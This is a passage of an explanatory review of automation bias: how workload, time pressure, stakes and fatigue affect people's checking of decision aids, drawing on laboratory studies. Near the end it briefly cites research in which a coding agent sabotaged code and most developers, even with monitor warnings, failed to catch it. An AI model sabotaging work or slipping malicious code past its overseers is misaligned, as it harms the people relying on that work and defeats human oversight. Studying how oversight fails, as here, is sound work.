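# How workload, time pressure, fatigue, accountability and teamwork affect automation bias

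## Errors people make with decision aids, and how a situation can change them

A decision aid is a system that flags events, diagnoses problems or recommends actions to a person who makes the final decision. Examples include spelling checkers and hospital software that warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations. These aids are usually right, and people who use them tend to do better than people who work alone, but users also make some errors they would not have made without the aid. Psychologists call the cause automation bias, in which a person relies on the aid's output, or the absence of an alert, instead of searching for evidence and weighing it.

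Since the 1990s, researchers have asked how often automation bias occurs and whether ordinary working conditions change it. These conditions are having other tasks to do, a short deadline, poor sleep, having to explain a decision to a superior, and sharing the job with a colleague. Many people suppose that pressure makes users rely more on the aid and that being accountable for the result prevents this. To test either idea, researchers need to define what counts as an error and establish how many errors people would have made without the aid.

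An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the aid did not flag it. For example, a writer might send a letter with "form" instead of "from" because the spelling checker accepts both words and did not underline the mistake. A commission error is following an aid's wrong advice even though available evidence contradicts it, as when a driver follows the navigation system past a no-entry sign into a one-way street.

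People can guard against both kinds of error by verification, which means checking an aid's output against independent information before acting on it. A traveller who reads a platform number on a phone and then looks up at the station board is verifying. Checking a second app fed by the same data would not count, because the information isn't independent. Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. A driver is complacent if they know their blind-spot warning light sometimes fails but have stopped looking over their shoulder before changing lanes. Because complacency depends on how much checking is warranted, a low rate of checking alone doesn't show that someone is complacent.

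### The 1999 flight experiment

People who watch dials for an hour miss things with or without a computer to help them, so omission errors might be ordinary lapses rather than an effect of the aid. In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this by giving the same events to people with an aid and people without one. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) described it as the first direct comparison of its kind. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives fuller figures.

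Eighty undergraduates took part, half of them with the aid. They worked on W/PANES, a flight-monitoring program from NASA's Ames Research Center that divides the screen into four. In one quarter, the participant continuously uses a joystick to keep a moving circle lined up with a symbol of the aircraft. In another, the aircraft crosses a map, and the participant presses a red or a blue button as it passes each waypoint. The aid uses a third quarter to announce events and tell the participant what to do. The gauges are below the aid's window. When one enters its red zone, the participant has ten seconds to press the matching button before the gauge returns to normal and the event counts as missed.

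Each person flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes, with 100 events in all. The aid prompted correctly on 88 events, gave no prompt on six, and on the other six gave a directive that contradicted the gauges or the map. The experimenters had told the aided group that the aid could miss events and give faulty information, but that the other instruments were always accurate. Participants could have responded correctly to every event by checking those instruments.

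Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not flag (41%), while those without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). The aided group also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong directives. One participant followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

Yet the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. On the 88 events that the aid handled properly, the aided group scored 83.03 and the unaided group 71.85. The aided group therefore got about eleven more events right where the aid worked and about six fewer where it failed. At those rates, the advantage would disappear if the aid failed on roughly one event in five, instead of 12 in 100, provided that people kept following it as before and that all errors were equally serious. Neither condition is safe to assume outside a laboratory. For example, missing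 an engine fire is more serious than missing a waypoint.

The result is odder because the participants underrated the aid. On average they thought it announced 81% of events, but it actually announced 94%. They found the work no easier than the unaided group did, and they steered no better, so there is little sign that the aid freed their attention for other things. Those who agreed afterwards that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for gauges and waypoints made more errors of both kinds. That is a correlation from a questionnaire, and people who had just relied heavily on the aid may have been describing what they did. The research group also ran experiments on two-person crews and on people who had to account for their performance.

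Results from students at a desktop computer may not apply to airline pilots, but Aviation Today also reported on simulated flights by professional pilots. On the way from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the pilots received a false engine-fire message, and nearly all of them shut the engine down. On a questionnaire after the flight, the same pilots answered that such a message was not enough to establish a fire.

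### Two other laboratory tasks

Much of the later evidence comes from two other simulations. *The Multi-Attribute Task Battery for Human Operator Workload and Strategic Behavior Research* (Comstock and Arnegard, 1992) describes one of them, a set of cockpit-like tasks that non-pilots can do. The participant monitors two warning lights and four dials, keeps a target centred with a joystick, and acts on radio messages only if they begin with the right call sign. Meanwhile, two fuel tanks drain, by default at 800 units a minute, and the participant has to hold each at 2,500 units by switching eight pumps on and off, some of which may fail.

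The battery is convenient for varying task load, the demands a job imposes, because experimenters can give some of these jobs to the computer and leave the rest to the person. Mental workload, by contrast, is the effort the person experiences. To measure it, the program can freeze the screen and show the NASA Task Load Index, six rating scales from 0 to 100 for things like time demands and frustration. NASA's *Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB-II)* is a later version of the software.

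AutoCAMS requires people to work out what has gone wrong, whereas both flight tasks mainly require them to notice things. In the version used in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), the participant supervises the life-support system of a space capsule. The system controls oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity by itself until a valve or sensor fails. An alarm then sounds, and an aid proposes a diagnosis. The participant must identify the fault and order the right repair, while also recording the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicking on an icon that appears at random.

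The readings needed to confirm that diagnosis stay hidden until the participant clicks on them, and each then remains visible for ten seconds. Most faults take two to four readings to verify, and the most complex ones also require a trial intervention in the system. The computer logs every click, so experimenters can compare the readings a person opened with those needed to verify the diagnosis. They can therefore measure verification directly, whereas W/PANES shows only whether the person responded.

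Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students on this task. They warned the 42 who had an aid that it was not perfect and told them to check it. During the experiment, the aid gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row and then a wrong one. Depending on the type of aid, between 36% and 50% of its users ordered the wrong repair. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly, which shows that it was not especially hard. Both groups had to make a diagnosis, which allows a comparison that was not possible in the 1999 experiment, where the unaided group received no directives and so could not commit a commission error.

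### What it takes to show that a situation matters

Baron and Kenny define a moderator as a variable that affects the direction or strength of the relation between two others. Here the relation is between using an imperfect aid and making errors. Time pressure moderates it if the aid causes more or fewer extra errors when people are short of time.

Suppose people without an aid get 10% of cases wrong when they have plenty of time and 25% wrong under time pressure. Others work on the same cases with an aid that gives wrong advice, and time pressure raises their error rate from 40% to 55%.

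| | Plenty of time | Under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without an aid | 10% | 25% |
| Errors with a wrong aid | 40% | 55% |
| Extra errors due to the aid | 30 points | 30 points |

Pressure raised errors in both rows, but it did not moderate the harm done by the aid, which was 30 points with or without pressure. If the error rate with a wrong aid under pressure had been 70%, the harm would have grown from 30 points to 45, and pressure would have been a moderator.

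An experimenter who tested only people with the aid would see errors rise from 40% to 55% and might well report, mistakenly, that pressure increases overreliance. Correcting that mistake requires an unaided group working on the same cases under the same conditions, and such groups are uncommon. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), a literature review, found that few studies had reported whether automation bias was statistically significant against a control condition.

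Kenny (2018) sets out the usual test as an equation:

Y = i + aX + bM + cXM

Let Y be the error rate in percent, let X be 1 with the wrong aid and 0 without it, and let M be 1 under pressure and 0 otherwise. Then Y = i + aX + bM + cXM, where c is the interaction. In the table, i is 10, a is 30, b is 15 and c is 0. The effect of the aid is a + cM, so pressure changes that effect only if c is not zero. In the version with 70% errors, c is 15.

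Whether a situation seems to change an aid's effect can depend on the units. Rohrer and Arslan point out in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* that interactions may appear or disappear with the choice of scale, and that outcomes with a floor and a ceiling, such as error rates, are prone to this. The aid in the table multiplies errors by four when people have time and by 2.2 under pressure, so someone using ratios could conclude from the same data that pressure makes the aid less harmful. Percentage points suit most practical questions better because they show how many more cases go wrong. But if unaided people in a study already fail most of the time, an aid has little room to make things worse on any scale.

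In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), David Lyell, Farah Magrabi and their co-workers ran an experiment with the necessary control. They had 120 senior medical students prescribe drugs for nine fictional patients, and each patient's drug list contained one dangerous error. Sometimes the software flagged the error, sometimes it missed the error and raised a false alarm about a safe drug, and sometimes it offered no alerts. The experimenters also varied the workload. Some scenarios were simple, some were simple but interrupted by a dose calculation, and some contained almost three times as much information.

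In simple scenarios, students missed 45.8% of the dangerous errors when they had no alerts and 79.2% when the alerts were wrong. With an interruption, they missed 54.8% and 79.3%, and in complex scenarios 48.3% and 75.0%. The wrong alerts therefore raised omission errors by 33 percentage points in simple scenarios, 25 with an interruption and 27 in complex scenarios. The increase was slightly smaller under the harder conditions, whereas it should have been larger if those conditions made people more dependent on alerts.

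Lyell and colleagues' data are too weak to support their conclusion that complexity and interruptions had no impact on automation bias. Neither change made unaided prescribing significantly worse, so the students may not have been under much strain. The statistical tests compared conditions in pairs and did not directly test whether the gap had changed. The experimenters also chose their sample size to detect differences of 25 points or more, and moderators usually have much smaller effects. Kenny estimates that even an interaction that is large by the standards of published research needs about 316 participants for an 80% chance of detection. Many experiments on automation bias have fewer than 100, so a null result from one of them is weak evidence that a condition makes no difference.

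Kenny also cautions that when people are not randomly assigned to conditions, a difference between the groups may have several explanations. If night-shift workers follow bad advice more often than day-shift workers, the cause may be fatigue, but it may also be experience, staffing or the kinds of cases that arrive at night. Randomly assigning people to the conditions removes this doubt.

### Agreement with an aid and error

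Reliance means acting on an aid's output, whether it is right or wrong, and overreliance means acting on it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure both, pairs overreliance with the opposite error, under-reliance, which means rejecting correct advice. A single rate of agreement with the aid mixes good decisions with bad ones.

A hypothetical reviewer decides 100 yes-or-no cases with an aid that is right in 90. With plenty of time, the reviewer accepts 80 of the 90 correct recommendations and 5 of the 10 wrong ones. The reviewer therefore agrees with the aid 85 times and makes 15 errors, 10 of them by rejecting correct recommendations. In a hurry, the same reviewer accepts 88 of the correct recommendations and 7 of the wrong ones. Agreement rises to 95 and overreliance rises from 5 cases to 7, but total errors fall to 9. Whether the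 hurried reviewer is doing better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If the two additional wrong acceptances are missed cancers and rejecting a correct recommendation leads only to a second scan, the slower pace is better.

Agreement with an aid does not show that a person relied on it, because the person may have reached the same answer independently. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) therefore asked participants for a diagnosis before showing them the advice. When the first answer was correct and the advice was wrong, they counted switching as overreliance and not switching as correct self-reliance. When the first answer was wrong and the advice was correct, they counted switching as correct reliance on the AI. They drew no conclusion about reliance when the first answer matched the advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance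 to build human-compatible AI* (2025) likewise notes that researchers often measure reliance on good and bad outputs separately.

The method requires people to make an initial judgement before the aid advises them, and in many jobs they do not. Someone watching gauges for an event that may never happen has no initial judgement for the aid to change, and an omission error involves no advice to accept or reject. For such work, the comparison has to be with people who do the same job without the aid.

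## What it costs to check an aid and what a check is worth

Checking an aid takes time and effort, and if the aid is usually right, most checks only confirm its output. Someone who skips a check may therefore be making a sensible choice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as the result of such choices. In their view, people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain by it, though not necessarily consciously. One way to put the idea into symbols is with four premises:

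1. Following wrong advice causes a loss, L.
2. The aid is wrong with probability p, and a check reveals the error with probability d.
3. On average, a check therefore saves p × d × L, and it costs c in time and effort.
4. People check when p × d × L is greater than c.

Only the last premise is a claim about behaviour, and it could be false. It concerns the person's own estimates of p, d, L and c, which may differ from the true values.

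As a hypothetical example, suppose an aid is wrong in 5% of cases, a check reveals 80% of its errors, and each error does 100 units of harm. A check is then worth 0.05 × 0.8 × 100, or 4 units. It is worth doing if it takes 2 units of time and effort, but not if it takes 5 because a second task is waiting.

Suppose a manager adds a personal penalty of 50 for each error. L rises to 150 and a check is worth 6, which exceeds its cost even with the second task waiting. If instead there is no penalty and the person expects a colleague to review the case afterwards and catch half the errors, the expected loss per error falls to 50. A check is then worth only 2, which does not exceed its cost even when nothing else is waiting.

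Time pressure should raise c, because each minute is worth more, and a hurried check may also reveal less, which lowers d. Fatigue could affect several terms at once, because tired people may find checking harder, notice less when they check, and care less about the outcome. If fatigue raised c from 2 to 3, a check worth 4 would still be worthwhile. If c stayed at 2 but d fell from 0.8 to 0.5, the check would be worth 2.5 and would still be worthwhile. If both changes happened together, checking would no longer be worthwhile, because c would be 3 and the check would be worth only 2.5.

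The arithmetic also suggests that the effect of accountability depends on whether people are penalized for errors or for skipping checks. A penalty of 50 for each error adds only 2 to the value of a check, because a check prevents an error in just one case out of 25. A penalty of 3 for each skipped check adds 3, because it applies whether or not the aid was wrong.

The formula omits the harm that checking can do. If checks led the person to reject 2% of the aid's correct advice, at a loss of 100 each time, the added loss would average 1.9 units per case and cancel nearly half the benefit.

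### When a missed failure is not complacency

If skipping a check can be the right choice, some errors will follow from good decisions. In the illustration, one person's checks cost 5 units each. Over 100 cases without checking, that person follows wrong advice five times and loses 500 units. Checking every case would also cost 500 units, and on average one error would still slip through and cost another 100. The total would be 600 units, so the person does better by not checking, despite making more errors.

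Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that even someone who divides their attention perfectly between several displays will miss some failures, so a missed failure does not prove complacency. To prove it, one has to show that the person looked less often than an optimal observer would have. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they also objected to the word "complacency" because using it blames the operator for what may be the fault of a badly designed system.

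Their standard is hard to meet, because someone first has to work out the optimal rate. SKYbrary, an aviation-safety reference site, describes this difficulty for people who supervise automated systems. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to work out optimal rates for the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, with the gauges automated and the steering and fuel tasks left to the participant. In a pilot study, people looked at one window at a time to the beat of a metronome, and the experimenters recorded how much they missed at each rate. Bagheri and Jamieson then assumed that a person has one glance per second to share among the three windows, and calculated that people would miss the least overall by looking at the gauges every 4.3 seconds, the steering display every 1.5 seconds and the fuel tanks every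 8.5 seconds.

They compared this benchmark with the eye movements of 24 participants from an earlier experiment. The group whose automation corrected 87.5% of malfunctions throughout had looked at the gauges less than the others and missed the most failures. This group and two of the three with less reliable automation divided their attention significantly worse than the model's optimum, so the shortfall was not unique to the group that seemed complacent. All the groups tended to move closer to the optimum over the four half-hour sessions, although the trend was not significant (p = 0.09). Bagheri and Jamieson considered this improvement inconsistent with complacency.

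However, their optimum is almost the same for automation that corrects 87.5% of malfunctions as for automation that corrects 56%, whereas on the cost-benefit account a more reliable aid gives people less reason to look. This is because of how Bagheri and Jamieson scored losses. Missing every failure in a ten-minute block counted the same whether there were two failures, as with the reliable automation, or seven. If each missed failure had counted equally, the optimal rate for the reliable automation would have been lower, and its users might have looked less complacent. Whether users are judged complacent therefore depends on how L is set, which can't be determined from eye movements.

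### Measuring the checks themselves

AutoCAMS has a simpler benchmark, the set of readings needed to verify each diagnosis. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, scored participants by the share of those readings they opened before ordering a repair. Their 23 engineering students opened 60% on average over the first nine faults, all of which the aid diagnosed correctly. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it. These students had opened 49% of the relevant readings on the earlier faults, compared with 89% for those who caught the error.

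This largely answers Moray and Inagaki, since the experimenters observed the incomplete checking directly, before the aid failed, rather than inferring it from the error. Still, a complete check is not necessarily optimal. The students received a flat €40, had two other tasks to do and had just seen the aid make nine correct diagnoses. Because c was substantial and L was little more than hurt pride, 60% might have been a reasonable amount of checking. However, the experimenters had told them to cross-check, which counts against them.

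The same experiment shows how people learn p. Half the students had seen the aid miss two of ten faults during training, while the others had only heard that it might fail. When the aid was silent, the first group opened 19 readings a minute and the second 14. In the first group, 18% overlooked the next fault the aid missed, compared with 80% in the second. Yet students who had seen the misses checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others. They seem to have formed separate estimates of how often it missed a fault and how often it misdiagnosed one.

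A low estimate of p can't explain every failure to check, though. Participants in the 1999 flight experiment underrated their aid and still relied on it too heavily.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, provide evidence about d. They had 88 engineering students use AutoCAMS with an aid whose last diagnosis was wrong. As soon as a student accepted or rejected that diagnosis, the program stopped and the experimenters asked what the student had seen. Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had opened every one, but four of them could not correctly report what the readings showed. Three, for example, said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. Only one student knew that the evidence contradicted the diagnosis and accepted it anyway.

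Eleven people are too few to estimate d, but their errors show that d depends on the person as well as the display. Most of the effort in a check is the thought needed to compare the readings. Someone who clicks without comparing them saves that effort but still appears, in a log of clicks, to have made a complete check, so an employer who counts checks could be counting incomplete ones.

In Reichenbach and colleagues' study, students who had met a wrong diagnosis early in the session were less likely to accept the last one (2 of 44 did, against 9 of 44 among the rest). That fits a higher estimate of p. But in the longer sessions, the early failure's effect on trust wore off over about 20 correct diagnoses, while these students went on opening nearly all the relevant readings. Habit seems to explain this better than the cost-benefit account does, because students who kept recalculating whether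 a check was worthwhile should have checked less as their trust recovered.

### Making checks easier

Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes to vary how much effort it took to check an AI's suggestions. Participants recruited online had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The mazes were easy (10 squares by 10), medium (25 by 25) or hard (50 by 50). In some conditions the AI also highlighted a route on the maze to explain its answer. When the answer was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could see the mistake without solving the maze.

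In the first experiment, with 340 people, participants who saw only the AI's suggestion overrelied on it more in medium mazes than in easy ones. Harder mazes may cause more errors even without an aid, so comparing people with and without the highlighted route gives better evidence. The route made no clear difference in easy or medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in hard ones, where it saved the most work.

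A second experiment replaced the highlighted line with written directions such as "left, up, right". These contained the same information but took more effort to follow, and people overrelied more with them than with the line. The written directions helped no more than having no explanation. Checking was easiest for the 15 people who saw a route that turned blue once it had gone through a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong answer. This condition hardly tests people's willingness to check, because the colour reveals the mistake.

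Vasconcelos and colleagues put a price on the effort. Each of 76 people chose between earning 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer credits for a maze that also came with an explanation. The researchers adjusted the lower payment after each choice to estimate how much each person would give up for the explanation. In medium mazes, people valued the highlighted line at about 19 credits more than the written directions (95% interval 10 to 28), or just under two cents a maze at the experiment's exchange rate. Such small sums can matter when the loss from an error is also small, as it was here.

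### Raising the stakes

The account also implies that people will check more when they have more to lose from errors. To test this, Vasconcelos and colleagues had each of 114 people solve hard mazes at two bonus rates, one cent and 50 cents per correct answer, in random order. Overreliance was lower at the higher rate, by an estimated 0.93 (95% interval 0.41 to 1.46). The size of these figures suggests that they are log-odds. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were about two and a half times as high at one cent as at 50.

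In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) expected a similar result and found the opposite. He asked people to diagnose an invented bone disease from X-rays of computer-generated creatures. The 52 participants in his analysis first judged 40 X-rays alone, then judged them again with advice from an AI that was right about 28 of them. Johnson told 24 participants that the disease was mild and offered them a bonus of £1.50, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75%. He told the other 28 that the disease was life-threatening and its treatment invasive, and offered them £4.50, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 90%.

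With the AI's advice, the high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis but was no more accurate. It also accepted significantly more of the AI's wrong diagnoses, a small to medium effect. Johnson then looked only at cases where a participant's first answer was right and the AI was wrong. The median participant kept the right answer 42% of the time under low stakes and 33% under high stakes, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054).

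The extra time people took under high stakes did not help them keep a correct first answer. Under low stakes, each additional standard deviation of time roughly tripled the odds of keeping it. High stakes multiplied that odds ratio by 0.32, which brings it to about 1, or no relation. These estimates therefore don't support Johnson's description of participants as deferring more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated.

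The most doubtful premise is that a check has a good chance, d, of revealing the error. The larger bonus and the more serious disease do seem to have made people try harder, as a higher L should, but their decisions didn't improve. Johnson suggests that the X-rays were complex enough to leave people unsure of their own judgement. A line through a wall proves that a maze suggestion is wrong, but nothing in the X-ray task gave comparable proof. When d is close to zero, no bonus can make a check worthwhile.

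A low d would explain why accuracy didn't improve, but not why people accepted more wrong advice. Johnson also suggests that people under pressure may defer to the AI because doing so spreads the responsibility. If so, a single L is too simple, because being wrong along with the AI may feel less bad than being wrong after overruling it. Higher stakes could widen that difference and push an unsure person towards the advice.

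Johnson's result is weak evidence on its own. His sample was small, and the groups differed on only one of his main performance measures, overreliance. He changed the bonus, the accuracy target and the description of the disease together, so any of them could have caused the difference. Both groups also rated the diagnoses as equally important, so the high-stakes group may not have felt that more was at stake. Vasconcelos and colleagues had twice as many participants, compared each person with themselves and tied the reward to each answer, but they used low-stakes puzzles that some people enjoyed. A better test would vary both the stakes and the chance of finding an error within the same task.

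## Several tasks at once and missed automation failures

The people who judged mazes and X-rays worked on one case at a time and had no other task. Many automated systems, by contrast, run by themselves for hours while the people responsible for them do other work. Checking such a system means looking away from that work, so the cost of a check, c, includes anything that goes wrong in the other work during the check. If the system fails silently and nobody checks it in time, the people responsible have made an omission error.

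### The 1993 experiments

Much of the research on how people miss automation failures while doing several tasks at once goes back to two experiments in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Both used a flight simulation like the Multi-Attribute Task Battery. In the first, 24 adults steered with a joystick and kept the fuel tanks level by hand while the computer monitored four engine gauges. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes this experiment more fully.

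In every ten-minute block, the pointers on the gauges drifted off centre 16 times. Usually the automation lit a red warning light and corrected the fault in four seconds. When it failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key. In one group, the automation corrected 14 of the 16 faults in every block for half the participants and 9 for the other half. In the second group, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next.

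Participants whose automation had constant reliability detected 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for those whose automation varied in reliability. The difference appeared within 20 minutes and lasted through all four half-hour sessions. When the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but still did worse than the other group.

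Both groups had the same average number of failures to catch, so these rates mean that the person and computer together dealt with about 95% of gauge malfunctions in the variable group and 81% in the constant group.

Within the constant group, it made no significant difference whether the automation missed 2 or 7 of the 16 malfunctions. This fits poorly with the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, because they have far more reason to check automation that misses 7. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that people form a fixed opinion of automation, regardless of its actual reliability. However, only a handful of people worked at each reliability level, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

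In the second experiment, participants had no steering or fuel to manage. They detected nearly all the failures, whether or not the reliability varied.

This contrast is the main reason to think that complacency requires competing tasks, but it comes from two separate experiments. Participants were randomly assigned to constant or variable reliability, but not to three tasks or one. The gap is too big to be explained by chance differences between participants, but the instructions are a more serious concern. Before the automated sessions of the first experiment, the experimenters told people to focus on steering and fuel because the computer would handle the gauges, though they also told them to supervise it and catch what it missed. Some participants may have neglected the gauges because they were following these instructions. The instructions can't explain why one reliability group did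 so much better than the other, since both groups heard them.

During ten minutes of practice, the participants did all three tasks by hand and detected most of the malfunctions. People therefore coped with three tasks without automation and with one task when it was automated, but did badly when they had three tasks and one was automated. We would expect this pattern if task load were a moderator. But the practice is an imperfect control, because it was short and the experimenters had asked for equal attention to all three tasks.

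### A radar screen with nothing else to watch

In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had 40 students watch 16 aircraft on a simulated radar screen for two hours and look for pairs at the same altitude on the same flight path. Half the students had an aid that announced such pairs, and the other half worked without one. The aid found 22 of the 24 pairs, missing one in the first half-hour and one near the end. The experimenters had warned the students that it would miss a few.

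The 20 students who had the aid detected 35 of the 40 pairs it missed (two for each student), and the unaided students detected 36 of the same 40. Thackray and Touchstone had expected the aid to make students less watchful. The results rule out a collapse like the one in 1993, but not a smaller effect. By a rough calculation, they are compatible with anything from a detection rate 16 percentage points lower with the aid to one 11 points higher.

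The aid slowed people down at first. Students with the aid took an average of 28.2 seconds to find the first pair the aid missed, significantly longer than the unaided group's 14.1 seconds. By the end of the session, the averages were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds. Each pair stayed on the screen for 90 seconds, so the students had time to respond despite the delay. In the flight simulation, a malfunction disappears after ten seconds, so a delay of that size would usually have meant a miss.

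The radar students also had to notice when three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude. This second task kept them looking at the same labels that would reveal a conflict. Steering and fuel management draw the eyes to other parts of the screen. The location of the other work may matter, as well as the amount.

### When failures are rare

The automation in the 1993 experiments failed far more often than an airline would accept. Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman tested a more realistic failure rate in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), with only one automation failure in a session. About half of the participants who were doing several tasks caught it.

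Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, had people fly by hand while monitoring several simulated aircraft displays. They also tested whether people would notice a single failure over three sessions. Detection was worse when the automation was more reliable and when the displays took more thought to monitor, and it declined as people gained experience with the system. The effect of reliability fits the cost-benefit account but contrasts with the 1992 report, which found no effect of reliability. This may be because Bailey and Scerbo's systems were much closer to perfectly reliable than those in the 1992 report.

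Bailey's dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (2004), describes a very similar pair of experiments and adds that people who reported more trust in the automation monitored it worse. Their trust may have made them careless, but they may also have kept their trust because they overlooked failures.

Single-failure experiments are realistic but imprecise, because each participant provides only one yes-or-no result, which is whether they noticed the failure. These experiments also can't show on their own that the other tasks caused the misses, since people may overlook a very rare event even when they have nothing else to do.

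Most participants in this research were students or others without flying experience. However, Metzger and Parasuraman, in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced air traffic controllers with an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When the aid was imperfect, the controllers detected a particular conflict better without it than with it.

### Where the attention goes

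A common explanation is that people with several tasks shift their attention to the ones they do by hand. If they neglect a joystick task, they soon see the target drift away, but automation usually keeps working when nobody watches it. On this view, "complacency" is a misleading word because the person is busy with other tasks, not idle.

Eye movements support part of this. In the recordings that Bagheri and Jamieson analysed, the group that missed the most failures also looked at the gauges least. In a second paper, *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour* (2004), they told participants how the automation's reliability depended on the context. Detection improved significantly in conditions that normally produce poor monitoring. This suggests that people can spare attention for the gauges when they know why they should look, although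 the comparison group came from earlier experiments.

Singh and colleagues (1997), in *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, tested whether people miss the failures because the gauges are at the edge of the screen by moving the automated task to the centre. Twelve people without pilot training each worked through four half-hour sessions. Six had automation that was always 87.5% reliable, and six had automation that alternated between 87.5% and 56.25%. Monitoring was again poor when reliability was constant and better when it varied. The experiment replicates the main result and shows that having the gauges in the middle of the screen isn't enough to make people watch them, but with six people in each group it can't show that position is irrelevant.

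If attention moves from the gauges to the manual tasks, people should do those tasks better. In a separate experiment in the 1992 report, the computer took over one of three tasks (steering, gauges or fuel) for ten minutes at a time, and the participant did the other two. People steered better when the computer had one of the other tasks, and they responded to the gauges faster when it had the steering or the fuel. But they noticed only 50% of the small deviations that the experimenters had built into the automated steering, 40% of those in the automated gauges and 25% of those in the automated fuel system. So automating a task frees attention for other work, at least at first, though the benefit to performance shrank with practice.

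The main experiment fits less well. The group with constant reliability neglected the gauges, yet it was no better at steering or managing fuel than the group that caught 82% of the failures. Singh and colleagues also found no sign that people who monitored better did worse on the other tasks.

Perhaps the scores for the manual tasks were too crude to show a small gain; fuel scores in the 1992 report did vary greatly from person to person. Or perhaps glancing at the gauges barely affects steering. In that case the constant group had little excuse for not looking, and its behaviour was closer to ordinary complacency than the attention account suggests. We can't tell from the eye movements whether looking elsewhere did people any good.

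*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* suggests another way a heavy load could matter. Busy people may stop tracking how well the automation is doing and rely on their earlier opinion of it. In the cost-benefit account, their estimate of p would stop changing. This is a conjecture, because the participants in that study had only one task.

One practical remedy is to return the automated task to the person from time to time. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested two ways of deciding when to do this, one based on a model and the other on the person's own performance. Both improved monitoring of the automation. Periods of manual control make sense if people neglect the gauges because checking them never seems necessary.

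### Whether other tasks are necessary

Near-perfect detection in a single-task experiment doesn't prove that people checked the automation enough, because they may have checked less than they should have and still caught nearly every failure.

Suppose people check the gauges at regular intervals and always recognize a displaced pointer. Each malfunction lasts ten seconds, so anyone who checks at least every ten seconds will catch them all. Someone with only the gauges to watch might check every two seconds without automation and every eight seconds with it. If adding the steering and fuel tasks tripled both intervals, that person would check every six seconds without automation and every 24 seconds with it.

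| | Time between looks | Malfunctions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Gauges only, no automation | 2 seconds | 100% |
| Gauges only, with automation | 8 seconds | 100% |
| Three tasks, no automation | 6 seconds | 100% |
| Three tasks, with automation | 24 seconds | 42% |

The figures are invented, but they reproduce the pattern of the 1993 experiments. Automation makes people look at the gauges a quarter as often whether or not they have other tasks, but they miss failures only when they have other tasks. Task load would then affect how much harm the reduced checking does, without causing the reduction. Finding out whether task load also reduces checking requires a record of how often people look when the gauges are their only task.

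Thackray and Touchstone's data come closest to such a record. The students were slow to detect the aid's first miss, which suggests that they had relaxed a little, even with one simple task. But they noticed the three Xs just as quickly with the aid as without it, so they seem to have kept scanning the screen. They may have put less effort into comparing altitudes, the harder part of the job and the part the aid was doing for them.

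Recent studies of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step computer tasks, show more clearly that people can miss failures while supervising only one system. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a single coding agent. The agent's work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly wrong, and sometimes defective with no outward sign. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks or never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and some had the evidence but misread it.

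*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) likewise found that people supervising an agent that operates a computer missed small errors with large consequences, and could rely on the agent too much if its overall procedure seemed reasonable. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, cite a study of over 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. Even when a monitor displayed explicit warnings, 56% accepted the malicious code.

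A defect in code may be harder to see than a drifting pointer, which is obvious to anyone who looks at it. The chance that a check reveals the error, d, can therefore be low even for someone with plenty of time and no distractions, so people can miss failures without having other tasks. To tell whether these misses are automation bias, other programmers would have to look for the same defects without having been handed the code by an agent, and they might miss many of them too. For failures that are easy to see, the large losses in these experiments have come when people had other work to do.

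### Several automated systems at once

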